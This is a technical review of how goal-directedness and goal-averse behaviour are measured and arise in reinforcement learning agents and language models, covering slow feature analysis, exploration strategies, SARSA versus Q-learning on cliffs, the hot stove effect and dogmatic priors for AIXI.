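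Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice is more troubling. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG's basic setting has a single agent, and the two argue that calculations allowing for mutual influence quickly become intractable. They also ask how to distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it, such as eating cheese from eating this piece of cheese now. They conclude that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues come close to this position when they describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides.

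### Return relative to random play

A simpler approach is to compare returns directly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (agent's return − random return) / (best return its capabilities allow − random return)

A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Scores can also be negative, which Everitt and colleagues call "anti-goal-directedness". The denominator separates motivation from ability, so an agent with poor skills can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

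Everitt and colleagues estimate a language model's ability by breaking a task into parts. In one task, the model has to choose two blocks and build the tallest possible tower from them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. They first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate an agent that estimates heights with the same accuracy and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The random baseline picks two blocks at random.

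A study in the spring of 2025 tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, while most models fell clearly short on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. This lack of effort lowers a model's score towards 0, whereas a model avoiding the goal would have to build towers shorter than random ones.

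The formula can register avoidance, but its scale is poorly suited to measuring it. If the 60/40 walker starts ten places from the food and can follow the optimal policy, its GD is (0.006 − 0.13) / (6.14 − 0.13), or about −0.02, which looks like indifference. No policy could score much lower from there, because a walker that never eats has a return of 0. In other tasks, a score can fall well below −1. One remedy is to divide a negative numerator by the difference between the return from random play and the worst possible return. The walker's score is then −0.95.

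The estimate of ability can also be wrong. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less motivation than large ones. If an agent also avoided success on the small tasks, it would seem less able than it is, and the smaller denominator would exaggerate its aversion on the full task. They also measure only the goal stated in the prompt, but a model might take few measurements because it was trained to keep its answers short.

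### Measures without a neutral point

Other measures place an agent between two extremes and don't mark where chance lies. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) introduces an "intention-quotient", which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also uses:

ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Each P is the probability that the agent, the worst policy or the best policy reaches the goal. An agent that avoids the goal as well as possible scores 0. But if random play almost never reaches the goal, an indifferent agent also scores nearly 0. Both works also account for the gap between the best and worst policies, because a small gap means the agent had little influence and its behaviour is weak evidence of intention.

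Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compare an agent's choices with those of an optimal policy. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. They recorded the share of its moves that were optimal and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its policy and the optimal one. This divergence is 0 when the two policies match and 1 bit when they never choose the same action. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew larger and had more walls. They warn that consistent failure may come from limited ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

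The mouse in the corridor shows how the scales compare. For GD, the table assumes the mouse can reach the cheese every time.

| Measure | Towards the cheese 80% of the time | Random | Away from the cheese 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Signed MEG | 0.19 | 0 | −0.19 |
| GD | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Intention-quotient | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Share of optimal moves | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
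| Divergence from the optimal policy, in bits | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

The last three measures can reveal avoidance only when compared with a random agent's score, which varies from task to task. For example, a mouse that chooses at random among four doors has an intention-quotient of 0.25.

Some measures do not fix a goal for the agent to avoid. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent optimising some function rather than a device that simply maps inputs to outputs. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the agents in this method are ε-greedy. An ε-greedy agent can't be averse to its own goal, so the method has to treat a walker that avoids food as either an agent with some other goal or a device.

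Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a randomly drawn reward function than from drawing a policy at random. They trained classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of policy in environments with ten states and four actions. The most informative feature was whether the policy took actions that left the agent in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less often. An agent that avoided one reward could still score high on this measure if its policy suited many others, and the score would not show which reward it was avoiding.

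Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to recover where the model represented itself and the goal. The probes recovered a coarse map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Probes could also help distinguish avoidance from error. If an agent heads for a goal that it represents in the wrong place, its moves will look averse on the true map but goal-directed on its internal map. If it locates the goal correctly and moves away, its moves will look averse on both maps.

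## Exploration that is set to avoid the goal

Some agents avoid the goal because an experimenter set them to. Schüler and colleagues set walkers to move away from a reward and calculated how useful the data from such walks would be for estimating V*. In their idealised tests, goal-averse walks gave better estimates than random walks, and goal-directed walks gave worse ones. In principle, then, goal-averse exploration might give a more accurate picture of where reward lies.

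This odd result comes from slow feature analysis (SFA), which processes the data before any value is estimated. The output of SFA depends heavily on where the walker spends its time.

### Finding what changes slowly

SFA searches a stream of data for quantities that change slowly. *Vision-Based Robot Navigation through Combining Unsupervised Learning and Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a film of a moving object. The brightness of a single pixel changes too fast to be very informative, but the object moves along a continuous path that is easy to follow. *Slow Feature Analysis* (Escalante-B. and Wiskott, 2012) reports that the method began as part of a model of the primate visual system and that engineers later used it to compress data and extract features.

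For a walker on a line, a feature y is a number attached to each place. SFA looks for the feature with the smallest average value of

(y at the next tick − y now)²

A feature with the same value everywhere would never change, but it would be useless, so SFA requires each feature to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. Each feature after the first must also be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The resulting features are ordered from slowest to fastest, and a program can use the first few as a compact description of where the walker is.

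All these averages run over time, so a place where the walker spends half its time counts for half of the total. Two walkers in the same environment can therefore produce different features. *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007) describes an example in a model of the hippocampal formation, a part of the brain involved in navigation. The model learned from what a simulated animal saw as it moved around. It developed units that responded to the animal's position, its head direction or what it was looking at, and which type appeared depended solely on how the animal moved.

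Researchers usually train slow feature analysis (SFA) on a random walk, ignore any reward, and fix the features before the agent starts to learn a task. This avoids the problem, but it requires a separate phase of random movement. Schüler and colleagues report that Hakenes and Glasmachers tried in 2019 to learn slow features and rewarded behaviour at the same time. Features that had worked well when learned beforehand made no significant difference or worsened performance when learned this way. One possible reason is that an agent stops moving at random as it gets better at finding reward.

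### Where the walker spends its time

A line of 11 places, with the goal in the middle, is small enough to work through by hand. At the goal, the walker steps left or right with equal probability. Everywhere else, it steps away from the goal with probability ζ and towards it with probability 1 − ζ. If it steps into the wall at either end, it stays where it is.

The quantity to find is the walker's occupancy, the long-run share of time it spends in each place. In the long run the walker crosses between two neighbouring places equally often in each direction, because it can't cross to the right twice without coming back in between. Write μ₀ for the occupancy of the goal and μ_d for the occupancy of a place d steps from it. Equating the crossings gives

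μ₀ × ½ = μ₁ × (1 − ζ)

μ_d × ζ = μ_(d+1) × (1 − ζ), for d of 1 or more

With ζ at 0.6, the walker spends about 2.9% of its time at the goal, compared with 9.1% at 0.5 and 18.7% at 0.4. At 0.6, it spends 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times as much time in each place next to the goal as at the goal, and every further step outwards multiplies the time by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Relative to the goal, the times on each side are therefore 1.25, 1.88, 2.81, 4.22 and 6.33. Adding both sides and the goal gives 33.97, so the goal's share is 1/33.97. With ζ at 0.4, the same sum is 5.34. With ζ at 0.5, the walker spends 1/11 of its time in every place.

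These differences multiply with distance, so on a long line even a slight preference has a huge effect. In an example from Schüler and colleagues, a walker on a line of 200 places steps left 52% of the time and right 48%. It spends about eight million times as long at the left end as at the right.

### Why rarely visited places get large features

Occupancy enters the requirement that a feature's average square be 1, which in full reads:

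the sum over all places of μ × y² = 1

No term in this sum is negative, so none can exceed 1. The size of a feature at a place with occupancy μ is therefore at most 1/√μ, which means the feature can be larger where the walker spends less time.

| ζ | Time at the goal | Time at each end | Largest possible feature at the goal | Largest possible feature at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, goal-directed | 18.7% | 3.1% | 2.3 | 5.7 |
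| 0.5, uniform | 9.1% | 9.1% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6, goal-averse | 2.9% | 18.6% | 5.8 | 2.3 |

A feature could reach the limit at one place only if it were zero everywhere else, which the zero-average requirement rules out. Schüler and colleagues therefore say that the bound doesn't prove that the slowest features follow this pattern, although they saw it in all their experiments. The relation is exact for the complete set of features (one per place, counting the constant). The squares of all the features at a place add up to 1/μ, which at the goal is 34.0 for the goal-averse walker and 5.3 for the goal-directed one.

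The search for slowness has the same effect. Every change in a feature adds to the average that SFA minimises, in proportion to how often the walker makes that step. Changes add little where the walker rarely goes, so features tend to be steep there and flat in the regions it visits often.

### Fitting the value function

Schüler and colleagues estimate V* with a weighted sum of the first few features, choosing the weights that minimise the squared error. V* is highest at the reward and falls on both sides. A goal-directed walker spends most of its time there, so its features are flat where V* peaks, and the weighted sum flattens the peak. A goal-averse walker's features are large and steep around the reward, so their weighted sum can easily form a peak.

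In the small example of the 11-place line, with γ at 0.95, V* falls from 10.26 at the goal to 7.94 at the ends. The slowest feature is positive on one side of the goal, negative on the other and zero at the goal, so it contributes nothing to the fit, because V* is symmetric about the goal. The fit depends on the second feature, which separates the middle from the ends. Between the goal and its neighbours, this feature changes by 0.45 for the goal-averse walker and by 0.15 for the goal-directed one.

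| ζ | Second feature at the goal | Second feature at the ends | Variation in V* not captured | The same, after scale correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, goal-directed | 0.85 | −2.44 | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5, uniform | 1.41 | −1.36 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.6, goal-averse | 2.58 | −0.80 | 1.7% | 4.9% |

The percentages are for a constant plus the two slowest features, with every place counted equally. (The last column refers to a correction explained below.)

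Schüler and colleagues' own experiments used the 200-place line and the 20-by-20 grid. They varied the position of the reward, the number of features and the strength of the preference for or against the goal, and tried both ζ-greedy and Boltzmann walkers. They calculated the exact long-run occupancies rather than simulating walks, and solved for the best possible features, which is equivalent to having unlimited data.

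On the line, ζ-greedy walkers that headed for the reward produced worse estimates than uniform or goal-averse ones. The gap was widest when the fit used few features, which is a problem for SFA because the method is meant to describe a place with a handful of numbers. The best results mostly came from the strongest aversion tested. Schüler and colleagues did not use stronger aversion because some places then had such low occupancy that the calculations became numerically unstable.

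On the grid, goal-averse behaviour again gave reliably better estimates, but by a smaller margin. The paper suggests this is because no square is very far from any other. The longest possible trip is 38 steps, compared with 199 on the line, so even the least-visited squares get a reasonable share of visits.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the fit counts errors equally at every place or in proportion to occupancy. It says that the fit uses ordinary least squares, which normally counts every place equally, but also that learning "leverages the stationary distribution", meaning the long-run occupancies. Weighting by occupancy would give a goal-averse walker an unfair advantage, because errors at the reward would hardly count. Equal weighting seems more likely, because weighting by occupancy should make the goal-directed fit most accurate near the reward, and the paper shows it too flat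 there. In the 11-place example, the three walkers also come out in the same order when every place counts equally, so the effect doesn't depend on the weighting.

### Three corrections

A designer who has only goal-directed data may want to repair the features. Schüler and colleagues test three ways of doing this.

One option is to change how the agent behaves while it collects data. A designer can add more random steps, but the agent then spends more time on poor actions. The designer can also switch from ζ-greedy to Boltzmann exploration. A Boltzmann walker's preference fades with distance from the reward, so it spreads its time much more evenly. On the 200-place line with food at place 90, a ζ-greedy walker with ζ at 0.6 spends about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as long at the far end as at the food. For a Boltzmann walker that behaves the same way right beside the food, the ratio is about 3,200.

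The second method, which the paper calls LRA correction, adapts learning rate adaptation from Franzius and colleagues. It divides each step's weight in the quantity that SFA minimises by the step's probability, so unlikely steps count for more. But the weight still includes the occupancy of the place where the step begins, so the main source of the distortion remains. The correction hardly changed the features of the walker with the 52% preference for stepping left.

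Scale correction adjusts the finished features without changing the data or the search. It multiplies each feature's value at each place by √μ. Since features tend to grow in proportion to 1/√μ, this cancels most of the difference in size. In the 11-place example, the second feature's value at the goal ranged from 0.85 to 2.58 before correction. After correction, it is 0.37, 0.43 and 0.44 for the goal-directed, uniform and goal-averse walkers. The three versions of this feature still differ in shape, for example in where they cross zero.

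For ζ-greedy walkers on the line, scale correction improved goal-directed features in every setting and mostly made goal-averse features worse. The last column of the table above shows the same pattern. For a goal-averse walker, √μ is smallest around the reward, so the correction shrinks the features where V* is largest and removes the useful distortion. On the grid, the correction had little effect on ζ-greedy features, and mostly made them worse.

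Combining scale correction with Boltzmann exploration worked much better:

| Environment | What gave the best estimates of V* |
|---|---|
| Line, goal-directed or slightly goal-averse | Boltzmann with scale correction, in most settings |
| Line, more strongly goal-averse | ζ-greedy without correction |
| Grid | Boltzmann with scale correction, in the great majority of settings |

On the grid, this combination also moved the best behaviour close to uniform, sometimes slightly goal-directed and sometimes slightly goal-averse. Without scale correction, goal-averse Boltzmann walkers had done best there for every number of features. The shift probably happened because the benefit of aversion came mostly from the size of the features. The correction evens out their size, leaving only differences in shape, and a mild Boltzmann preference changes the shape very little. LRA correction never gave the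 best result in either environment.

Avoiding the goal is therefore one way to get good features, though not the best one on the grid, and it acts as a crude substitute for rescaling. Schüler and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a designer could also over-correct goal-directed features until they resembled goal-averse ones, which would give the benefit without a walker that avoids the reward. Full over-correction fails on the 11-place line. Rescaling the goal-directed features as if they had come from the walker with ζ at 0.6 raises the uncaptured variation from 4.5% to 8.8%, because the features change size but keep their original shape. A smaller over-correction, or a fit with more features, might do better.

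### What a real learner would need

Schüler and colleagues list several idealisations, two of which matter a great deal for goal-averse data. First, they calculated V* directly from the rules of the environment and used it as the target of the fit, whereas a real agent has to estimate V* from the rewards it receives. Second, they assumed unlimited data, so even a place with an occupancy of one in a billion billion had a perfectly accurate feature.

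With ζ at 0.6, each step nearer the goal divides the number of visits by 1.5, so a place 100 steps nearer gets about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ times as many. On the 200-place line with food at place 90, the walker is at the food for about one tick in 6 × 10¹⁹. Even at a billion ticks a second, its visits would be about 1,900 years apart on average. In practice it would never find the food, so it would have no data from which to calculate the large, steep features that are supposed to help.

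Milder aversion makes the problem manageable. With ζ at 0.52, the walker is at the food for about one tick in 100,000. The Boltzmann walker described above is there for about one in 300,000. A computer program can realistically run long enough to sample these visits, although the estimates would still be noisiest around the reward, where their accuracy matters most for the fit. An experimenter could also keep restarting the walker near the food, but that would change the occupancies and therefore the features.

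The method is also circular, because both the ζ-greedy and the Boltzmann policy use Q* to decide which way is "away". A walker can therefore avoid the reward reliably only if someone already knows where it is. The paper notes that an agent could use its current estimates instead, but early in training those may be little better than guesses. The method makes most sense for someone who knows the values in one setting and wants features to reuse in another. But the features are better suited to the region around the old reward, and could be a handicap if the new reward is somewhere else. On the line, a new reward at the end where the goal-averse walker spent its time would be in the region where its features are flattest.

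These walkers also did not learn to avoid anything, since their designers fixed ζ or β in advance. A program could fit V* to goal-averse data and then use it to walk straight to the food.

In his doctoral thesis, *New extensions and perspectives on Slow Feature Analysis*, which includes this work, Schüler (2025) suggests that the misalignment between slowness and goal-directed behaviour may explain earlier failures to learn slow features and goal-directed behaviour together. This remains a hypothesis because the experiments did not train the two together. The group's project page at the Institut für Neuroinformatik, *Probabilistic Perspectives on Slow Feature Analysis*, lists the 2025 paper as a preprint and lists no follow-up publication.

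The question of which behaviour to learn from also applies to methods other than SFA. On a Markov chain, the best slow features are the same as those from Laplacian eigenmaps, a better-known technique that treats states as points in a network and derives features from how the walker moves between them. Böhmer and Grünewälder (2013) compared SFA with this family of methods for estimating values, including on a real robot, and found a modified version of SFA best suited to one standard learning algorithm. Researchers still use Laplacian features, and *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) defines them relative to a particular policy. These features may show the same distortion in size, depending on how the designer scales them, since some versions build in the equivalent of scale correction. *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*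 (2026) analyses how well such features can represent values when the data comes from a non-uniform policy. It also considers the error from learning the features from data, which Schüler and colleagues set aside, and suggests that the analysis could help practitioners choose the behaviour policy.

### Choosing the worst-rated action on purpose

In *Counteractive RL*, Korkmaz (2026) also collects data through deliberately bad choices, but for a different reason. The method changes ε-greedy exploration slightly, so that with probability ε the agent takes the action it currently rates lowest instead of a random one.

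The argument for taking the lowest-rated action is that the agent learns more from each step early in training. Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards a target, and the larger the gap between the two, called the temporal difference, the larger the update. Early in training, the estimates come from a randomly initialised neural network and bear little relation to what the actions are worth. Suppose four actions have estimates of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, none brings an immediate reward, and the best estimate in the next state is 0.3 whichever action the agent takes. With γ at 0.95, the target for every action is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. The temporal difference is therefore 0.285 + 0.3 = 0.585 for the lowest-rated action, while for an action picked at random it averages 0.285. The difference of 0.3 is the distance between the average estimate and the lowest one, which Korkmaz calls the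 disadvantage gap.

Korkmaz proves that the temporal difference of the lowest-rated action exceeds that of a random action by at least this gap, less an allowance for two assumptions. These are that the lowest-rated action gives the same immediate reward as a random one, and that the best estimate changes little from one state to the next. Both are plausible for an untrained network but become less so as it learns.

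Korkmaz first tried the method on a chain of ten states, where the agent must reach the end to get a reward and one of its actions sends it back to the start. The method found the best policy faster than both ε-greedy and a method that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. The main test used 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of experience in each and five training runs. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

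| Method | Median score | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated action with probability ε | 0.093 | 0.376 |
| ε-greedy | 0.038 | 0.294 |
| NoisyNetworks, which adds random noise inside the network | 0.046 | 0.191 |

The median is about 2.5 times the ε-greedy median, an increase of roughly 146%, not the 248% Korkmaz describes. It is less than a tenth of human performance. At the 80th percentile, the increase over ε-greedy is 28%.

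Despite its name, the method hardly ever amounts to goal-averse behaviour. Early in training, as Korkmaz points out, the lowest-rated action is effectively random with respect to Q*, so the agent avoids the actions its arbitrary estimates favour, not the reward. Later, when the estimates are good, its exploratory steps do take the worst action, but the rest of the time it takes the action it rates highest. On the chain, ε was between 0.15 and 0.25, so an agent with accurate estimates would choose optimally at least 75% of the time, far above the rate for random choice. Korkmaz's results support deliberately taking actions that look bad to an agent with poor estimates, but they don't show that an agent learns more from actions that are in fact bad.

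### Exploring without regard to reward

In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) dropped the two most important idealisations in the work on slow features. Their agent had to discover the reward itself and learned from a limited record of its own movements. Instead of SFA, they used a neural network that predicted where each move would lead and whether there would be a reward there, and they examined the internal states it developed.

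The environment was a branching maze of 127 positions with a reward at one dead end, modelled on a laboratory maze in which thirsty mice look for water. In its exploratory mode, the agent chose moves it expected to be informative. At each exploratory step, it had a probability p of switching to a reward-driven mode, which lasted until it reached the reward. It then had to explore for at least seven steps. When p was 0, it always explored and ignored the reward.

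The more reward-driven agents visited fewer branches and learned a less accurate model of the maze. Their internal states also grouped positions at similar depths and moves in the same direction less clearly. Strongly reward-driven agents often failed to learn where the reward was, because they kept following an incomplete map and rarely saw anything that would correct it. Agents that only explored learned the maze well but were slow to reach the reward, since nothing in their behaviour made them return to it. Reward-seeking was most efficient when p was between about 0.025 and 0.05.

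Shilova and colleagues then trained the same network on the recorded paths of real mice. Paths from the more exploratory mice produced internal states like those of the exploratory agents, while paths from mice that kept to fewer parts of the maze produced states like those of the reward-driven agents. The experimenters did not control what made the mice behave differently, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between agents.

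These results agree with Schüler and colleagues' finding that data from reward-seeking behaviour produces poorer internal descriptions, and they come from a different learning method. They don't test the other half of that study's findings, because none of the agents avoided the reward. The purely exploratory agents still learned its location reliably. A learner that has to find the reward itself may get much of the benefit by ignoring the reward most of the time, without the risk of never reaching it.

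## How exploration can teach an agent to stay away from reward

Designers can build an agent to avoid reward, but an agent can also learn to avoid reward while trying to maximise it. This happens when exploration makes the path to the reward look worse than it is, or when the agent stops exploring before it can correct a wrong estimate.

### Learning from one's own slips

Suppose an agent stands at one end of a bridge. It gets 0 for staying there and +10 for crossing, which takes four steps. At each step there is a probability δ that an exploratory action takes it over the edge, for a reward of −100. Rewards are not discounted. Q* is 10 for setting out and 0 for staying, because an optimal agent never steps off.

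SARSA and Q-learning arrive at different values for setting out. With a learning rate α, a next state s′ and a next action a′, their updates are:

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, b) over all actions b) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose both methods value the step onto the last plank at 10. The agent takes that step and then, while exploring, walks off the edge, an action both methods value at −100. With α at 0.1, SARSA lowers its estimate for the step onto the plank to 10 + 0.1 × (−100 − 10) = −1. Q-learning leaves it at 10, because the best action on the last plank is still to continue across.

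Safe crossings raise SARSA's estimate again. Over many trips, its estimate of the value of setting out settles at the average result, including slips, which is 110 × (1 − δ)⁴ − 100.

| Chance of a slip at each step | Chance of getting across | Value of setting out, SARSA | Value of setting out, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 5.7 | 10 |
| 2% | 92% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 2.5% | 90% | −0.6 | 10 |
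| 5% | 81% | −10.4 | 10 |

If the chance of stepping over the edge is above about 2.4% per step, SARSA assigns a negative value to setting out, so the agent learns to stay put. Ordinary exploration is enough to cause this. If one action in four leads over the edge, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 takes it 2.5% of the time.

The agent that stays put is goal-averse in its choices, since it nearly always picks the action with the lower Q*. Its results don't count as averse, because a random agent would do worse by often setting out and usually falling. SARSA's values are correct for an agent that will keep slipping as it explores. They become a problem when the designer switches exploration off after training, because the agent could then cross safely but has learned not to try.

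Q-learning avoids this problem, but the agent falls more often during training. At a slip rate of 5%, the agent keeps setting out and loses an average of 10.4 per attempt.

### What happens on published cliffs

Researchers usually show the difference between Q-learning and SARSA on a grid with a cliff along one edge. In Jensen's version, the agent gets a reward of −100 for falling off the cliff, +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. With ε at 0.3, Q-learning learned to walk right along the edge, while SARSA learned to keep a safe distance. Jensen also calculated values for an agent that moves at random. Squares near the cliff had low values even when they were close to the goal, because a random agent often falls from them.

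In *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) compared three methods, including Q-learning and Expected SARSA, on a cliff-walking task where the penalty was 5 for a fall and 1 for an ordinary step. With the exploration rate ε fixed at 0.1, the Q-learning agent soon had a rough estimate of Q*, walked along the edge and kept falling. The Expected SARSA agent, whose updates average over the possible next actions instead of using the one taken, quickly learned to avoid the cliff.

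Their own method, G-learning, avoided the cliff even better, although it is off-policy. It adds a penalty for policies that differ from random choice, and reduces the penalty as data accumulates. Near the edge, a safe policy must almost never step toward the cliff, which incurs a large penalty. Early in training, G-learning therefore prefers routes where random steps do little harm. In principle this caution is temporary, because the method turns into Q-learning as the penalty fades.

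An agent loses little by taking a longer route that still reaches the goal. In *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a version of SARSA with an added risk term fell off a cliff less often and earned more reward than both standard methods. Caution about falling makes an agent avoid the reward itself only when every route is dangerous, as on the bridge.

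Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, built a maze of this kind. A narrow passage beside a cliff separates the agent from a goal worth 1, and falling ends the episode with a reward of −1. Three squares on the agent's side pay 0.0001 per visit, so an agent that stayed on them forever would collect at most 0.01 in discounted reward. The researchers set ε to 0.3 because an agent that explored less would rarely get through the passage. With that much random movement, the best policy is to stay on the near side and give up a reward at least a hundred times larger.

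### Exploration-conscious learning

Shani and colleagues were studying a deliberate form of this caution. An exploration-conscious agent looks for the best policy given that it will act at random with probability ε. One way to do this is to replace the Q-learning target with:

r + γ × [(1 − ε) × (the largest Q(s′, b)) + ε × (the average Q(s′, b))]

Another way is to treat exploration as part of the environment. The agent then assigns each result to the action it chose, even if exploration replaced that action with another. On the bridge, a fall would count against the decision to keep walking.

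Shani and colleagues tested both versions on five Atari video games in which one wrong move can end play suddenly. With ε at 0.01 in training and 0.001 in testing, the second version scored 2,686 on *Frostbite*, compared with 1,720 for the standard method, and 12,846 on *Riverraid*, compared with 9,049. It scored slightly lower on *Breakout*, 392 against 402. Accounting for its own exploratory moves therefore often helps an agent earn reward, and avoidance is a side effect in places where those moves would lose too much reward.

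How much reward an agent gives up depends on how bad a single random action can be. Let L be the most an agent can lose, in any state, by acting at random once and optimally afterwards. Shani and colleagues prove that, compared with an optimal policy, the agent loses at most ε × L / (1 − γ) plus a term for errors in its estimates. On the walker's line, L is less than 0.5, because the next step can undo a wrong one. On the last plank of the bridge, where one action in four leads over the edge, a random action loses 27.5 on average.

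This suggests exploring less where mistakes do a lot of harm. In the maze, Shani and colleagues lowered ε to 0.1 in the passage and the two squares around it, and left it at 0.3 elsewhere. Both exploration-conscious methods improved, while Q-learning did not. But someone has to know in advance where the dangerous places are.

Removing exploration after training is less effective. Shani and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for a given ε never does worse when the agent acts with a smaller ε. But if the policy is to stay off the bridge, reducing ε does not change that.

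Designers can instead reduce ε during training. In *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022), every algorithm earned more on a standard cliff-walking task when ε shrank with the number of visits to a state than when it stayed constant. According to Rawat, on-policy learning with ε-greedy exploration still reaches Q*, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often while ε falls to zero.

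On the bridge, ε therefore has to decrease slowly. Once it drops below about 0.094, crossing becomes worthwhile, but the agent's estimates still reflect its earlier falls. The agent has to set out many more times, by exploration alone, before its estimates adjust. If ε reaches zero too soon, the agent will stay put permanently.

### One bad result can end the search

An agent can make the same mistake without slipping. Suppose it chooses repeatedly between a certain reward of 0 and an option that gives +10 with probability 0.3 and −2 otherwise. The option's expected reward is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6. A greedy agent tries the option once, then keeps choosing it as long as the option's average reward so far is at least 0.

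The first payoff has a 70% chance of being −2. If it is, the agent switches to the sure 0 and never tries the risky option again, so its estimate of that option never changes. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described this in 2001 as the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

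An early win makes the agent safer but not safe. After a first payoff of +10, six losses in a row would still bring the average below 0. More generally, the agent gives up once losses have outweighed wins by six losses' worth from that point. If q is the probability that it ever gives up, then

q = 0.7 + 0.3 × q⁶

The relevant solution is about 0.76, so roughly three in four agents eventually abandon an option that is better than the alternative. With a fixed learning rate, all of them do, because old wins count for less and less, and a long enough run of losses will take an agent's estimate below 0 whatever its earlier results. When α is 0.1, 18 losses in a row are always enough, and an agent that keeps playing is certain to have such a run eventually.

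An agent that has given up is goal-averse by both definitions. It never takes the action with the higher Q*, and its average reward per choice is 0, compared with 0.8 for a random agent.

This happens because the agent corrects only some of its errors. If it overrates an option, it keeps choosing that option and learns that it is worse than expected. Fox and colleagues describe this self-correction in Q-learning, where an overly optimistic estimate draws the agent towards a state and the extra visits improve the estimate. An agent that underrates an option avoids it and learns nothing more about it. Greedy learning therefore leaves more pessimistic errors than optimistic ones, even if the initial estimates were accurate on average.

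Exploration can also help agents find larger rewards. Jensen placed two goals, worth 20 and 50, in a grid and found that agents with some random exploration could be more likely to discover the larger one, while purely greedy agents could settle for the smaller. Jensen used a learning rate of 1 here because the effect was less reliable at lower rates, where all the agents explored more of the grid.

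The simplest remedy is to keep trying both options. With ε at 0.1, the agent takes the risky option at least 5% of the time, and its average will approach 1.6. Another remedy is to start with an optimistic estimate. If the agent starts as though it had already received one payoff of +10, the chance that it ever gives up falls from 76% to 19%, and with three such payoffs it falls to about 1%. Some methods that learn from a fixed set of data do the opposite and use pessimistic estimates.

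A third remedy is to reason explicitly about uncertainty. Suppose an agent knows the two possible payoffs but not their probabilities, and initially considers every probability of winning equally likely. After one loss it estimates the chance of a win at one in three, so it still expects to gain 2 from the next try. It would expect a negative average payoff only after five losses in a row, and the chance of starting with five losses is 17%. An agent that also considered what it might learn would continue even longer.

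### Beliefs that rule out a test

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this reasoning can fail badly without reasonable starting beliefs. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives each a starting probability, updates these probabilities from experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers have treated it as an ideal of intelligent behaviour.

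The starting probabilities are called a prior, and Leike and Hutter construct one they call dogmatic. They pick any policy that a program could carry out and give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which is the worst possible outcome because rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1.

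Suppose a walker's policy is to stay in the left half of a line, where it expects an average reward of 0.06. Its prior puts about 95% of the weight on the punishing environment and 5% on ordinary ones. Even if the right half gave a reward of 1 at every tick in the ordinary environments, the walker would expect at most 0.05 from going there, so it stays where it is. Staying provides no evidence against the threat, because both kinds of environment look the same from the left half.

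The walker would leave if it came to expect almost nothing from staying, but Leike and Hutter can set this threshold anywhere above zero. They prove that, with a suitable prior, AIXI's return in any environment comes as close as desired to that of a chosen policy. If that policy walks away from food, an agent that always maximises its expected reward would behave like one that avoids reward.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for agents with a limited lifespan, under which all actions look equally good. An agent with this prior isn't averse to anything, since its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. More broadly, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence if the measure uses a different prior from AIXI's.

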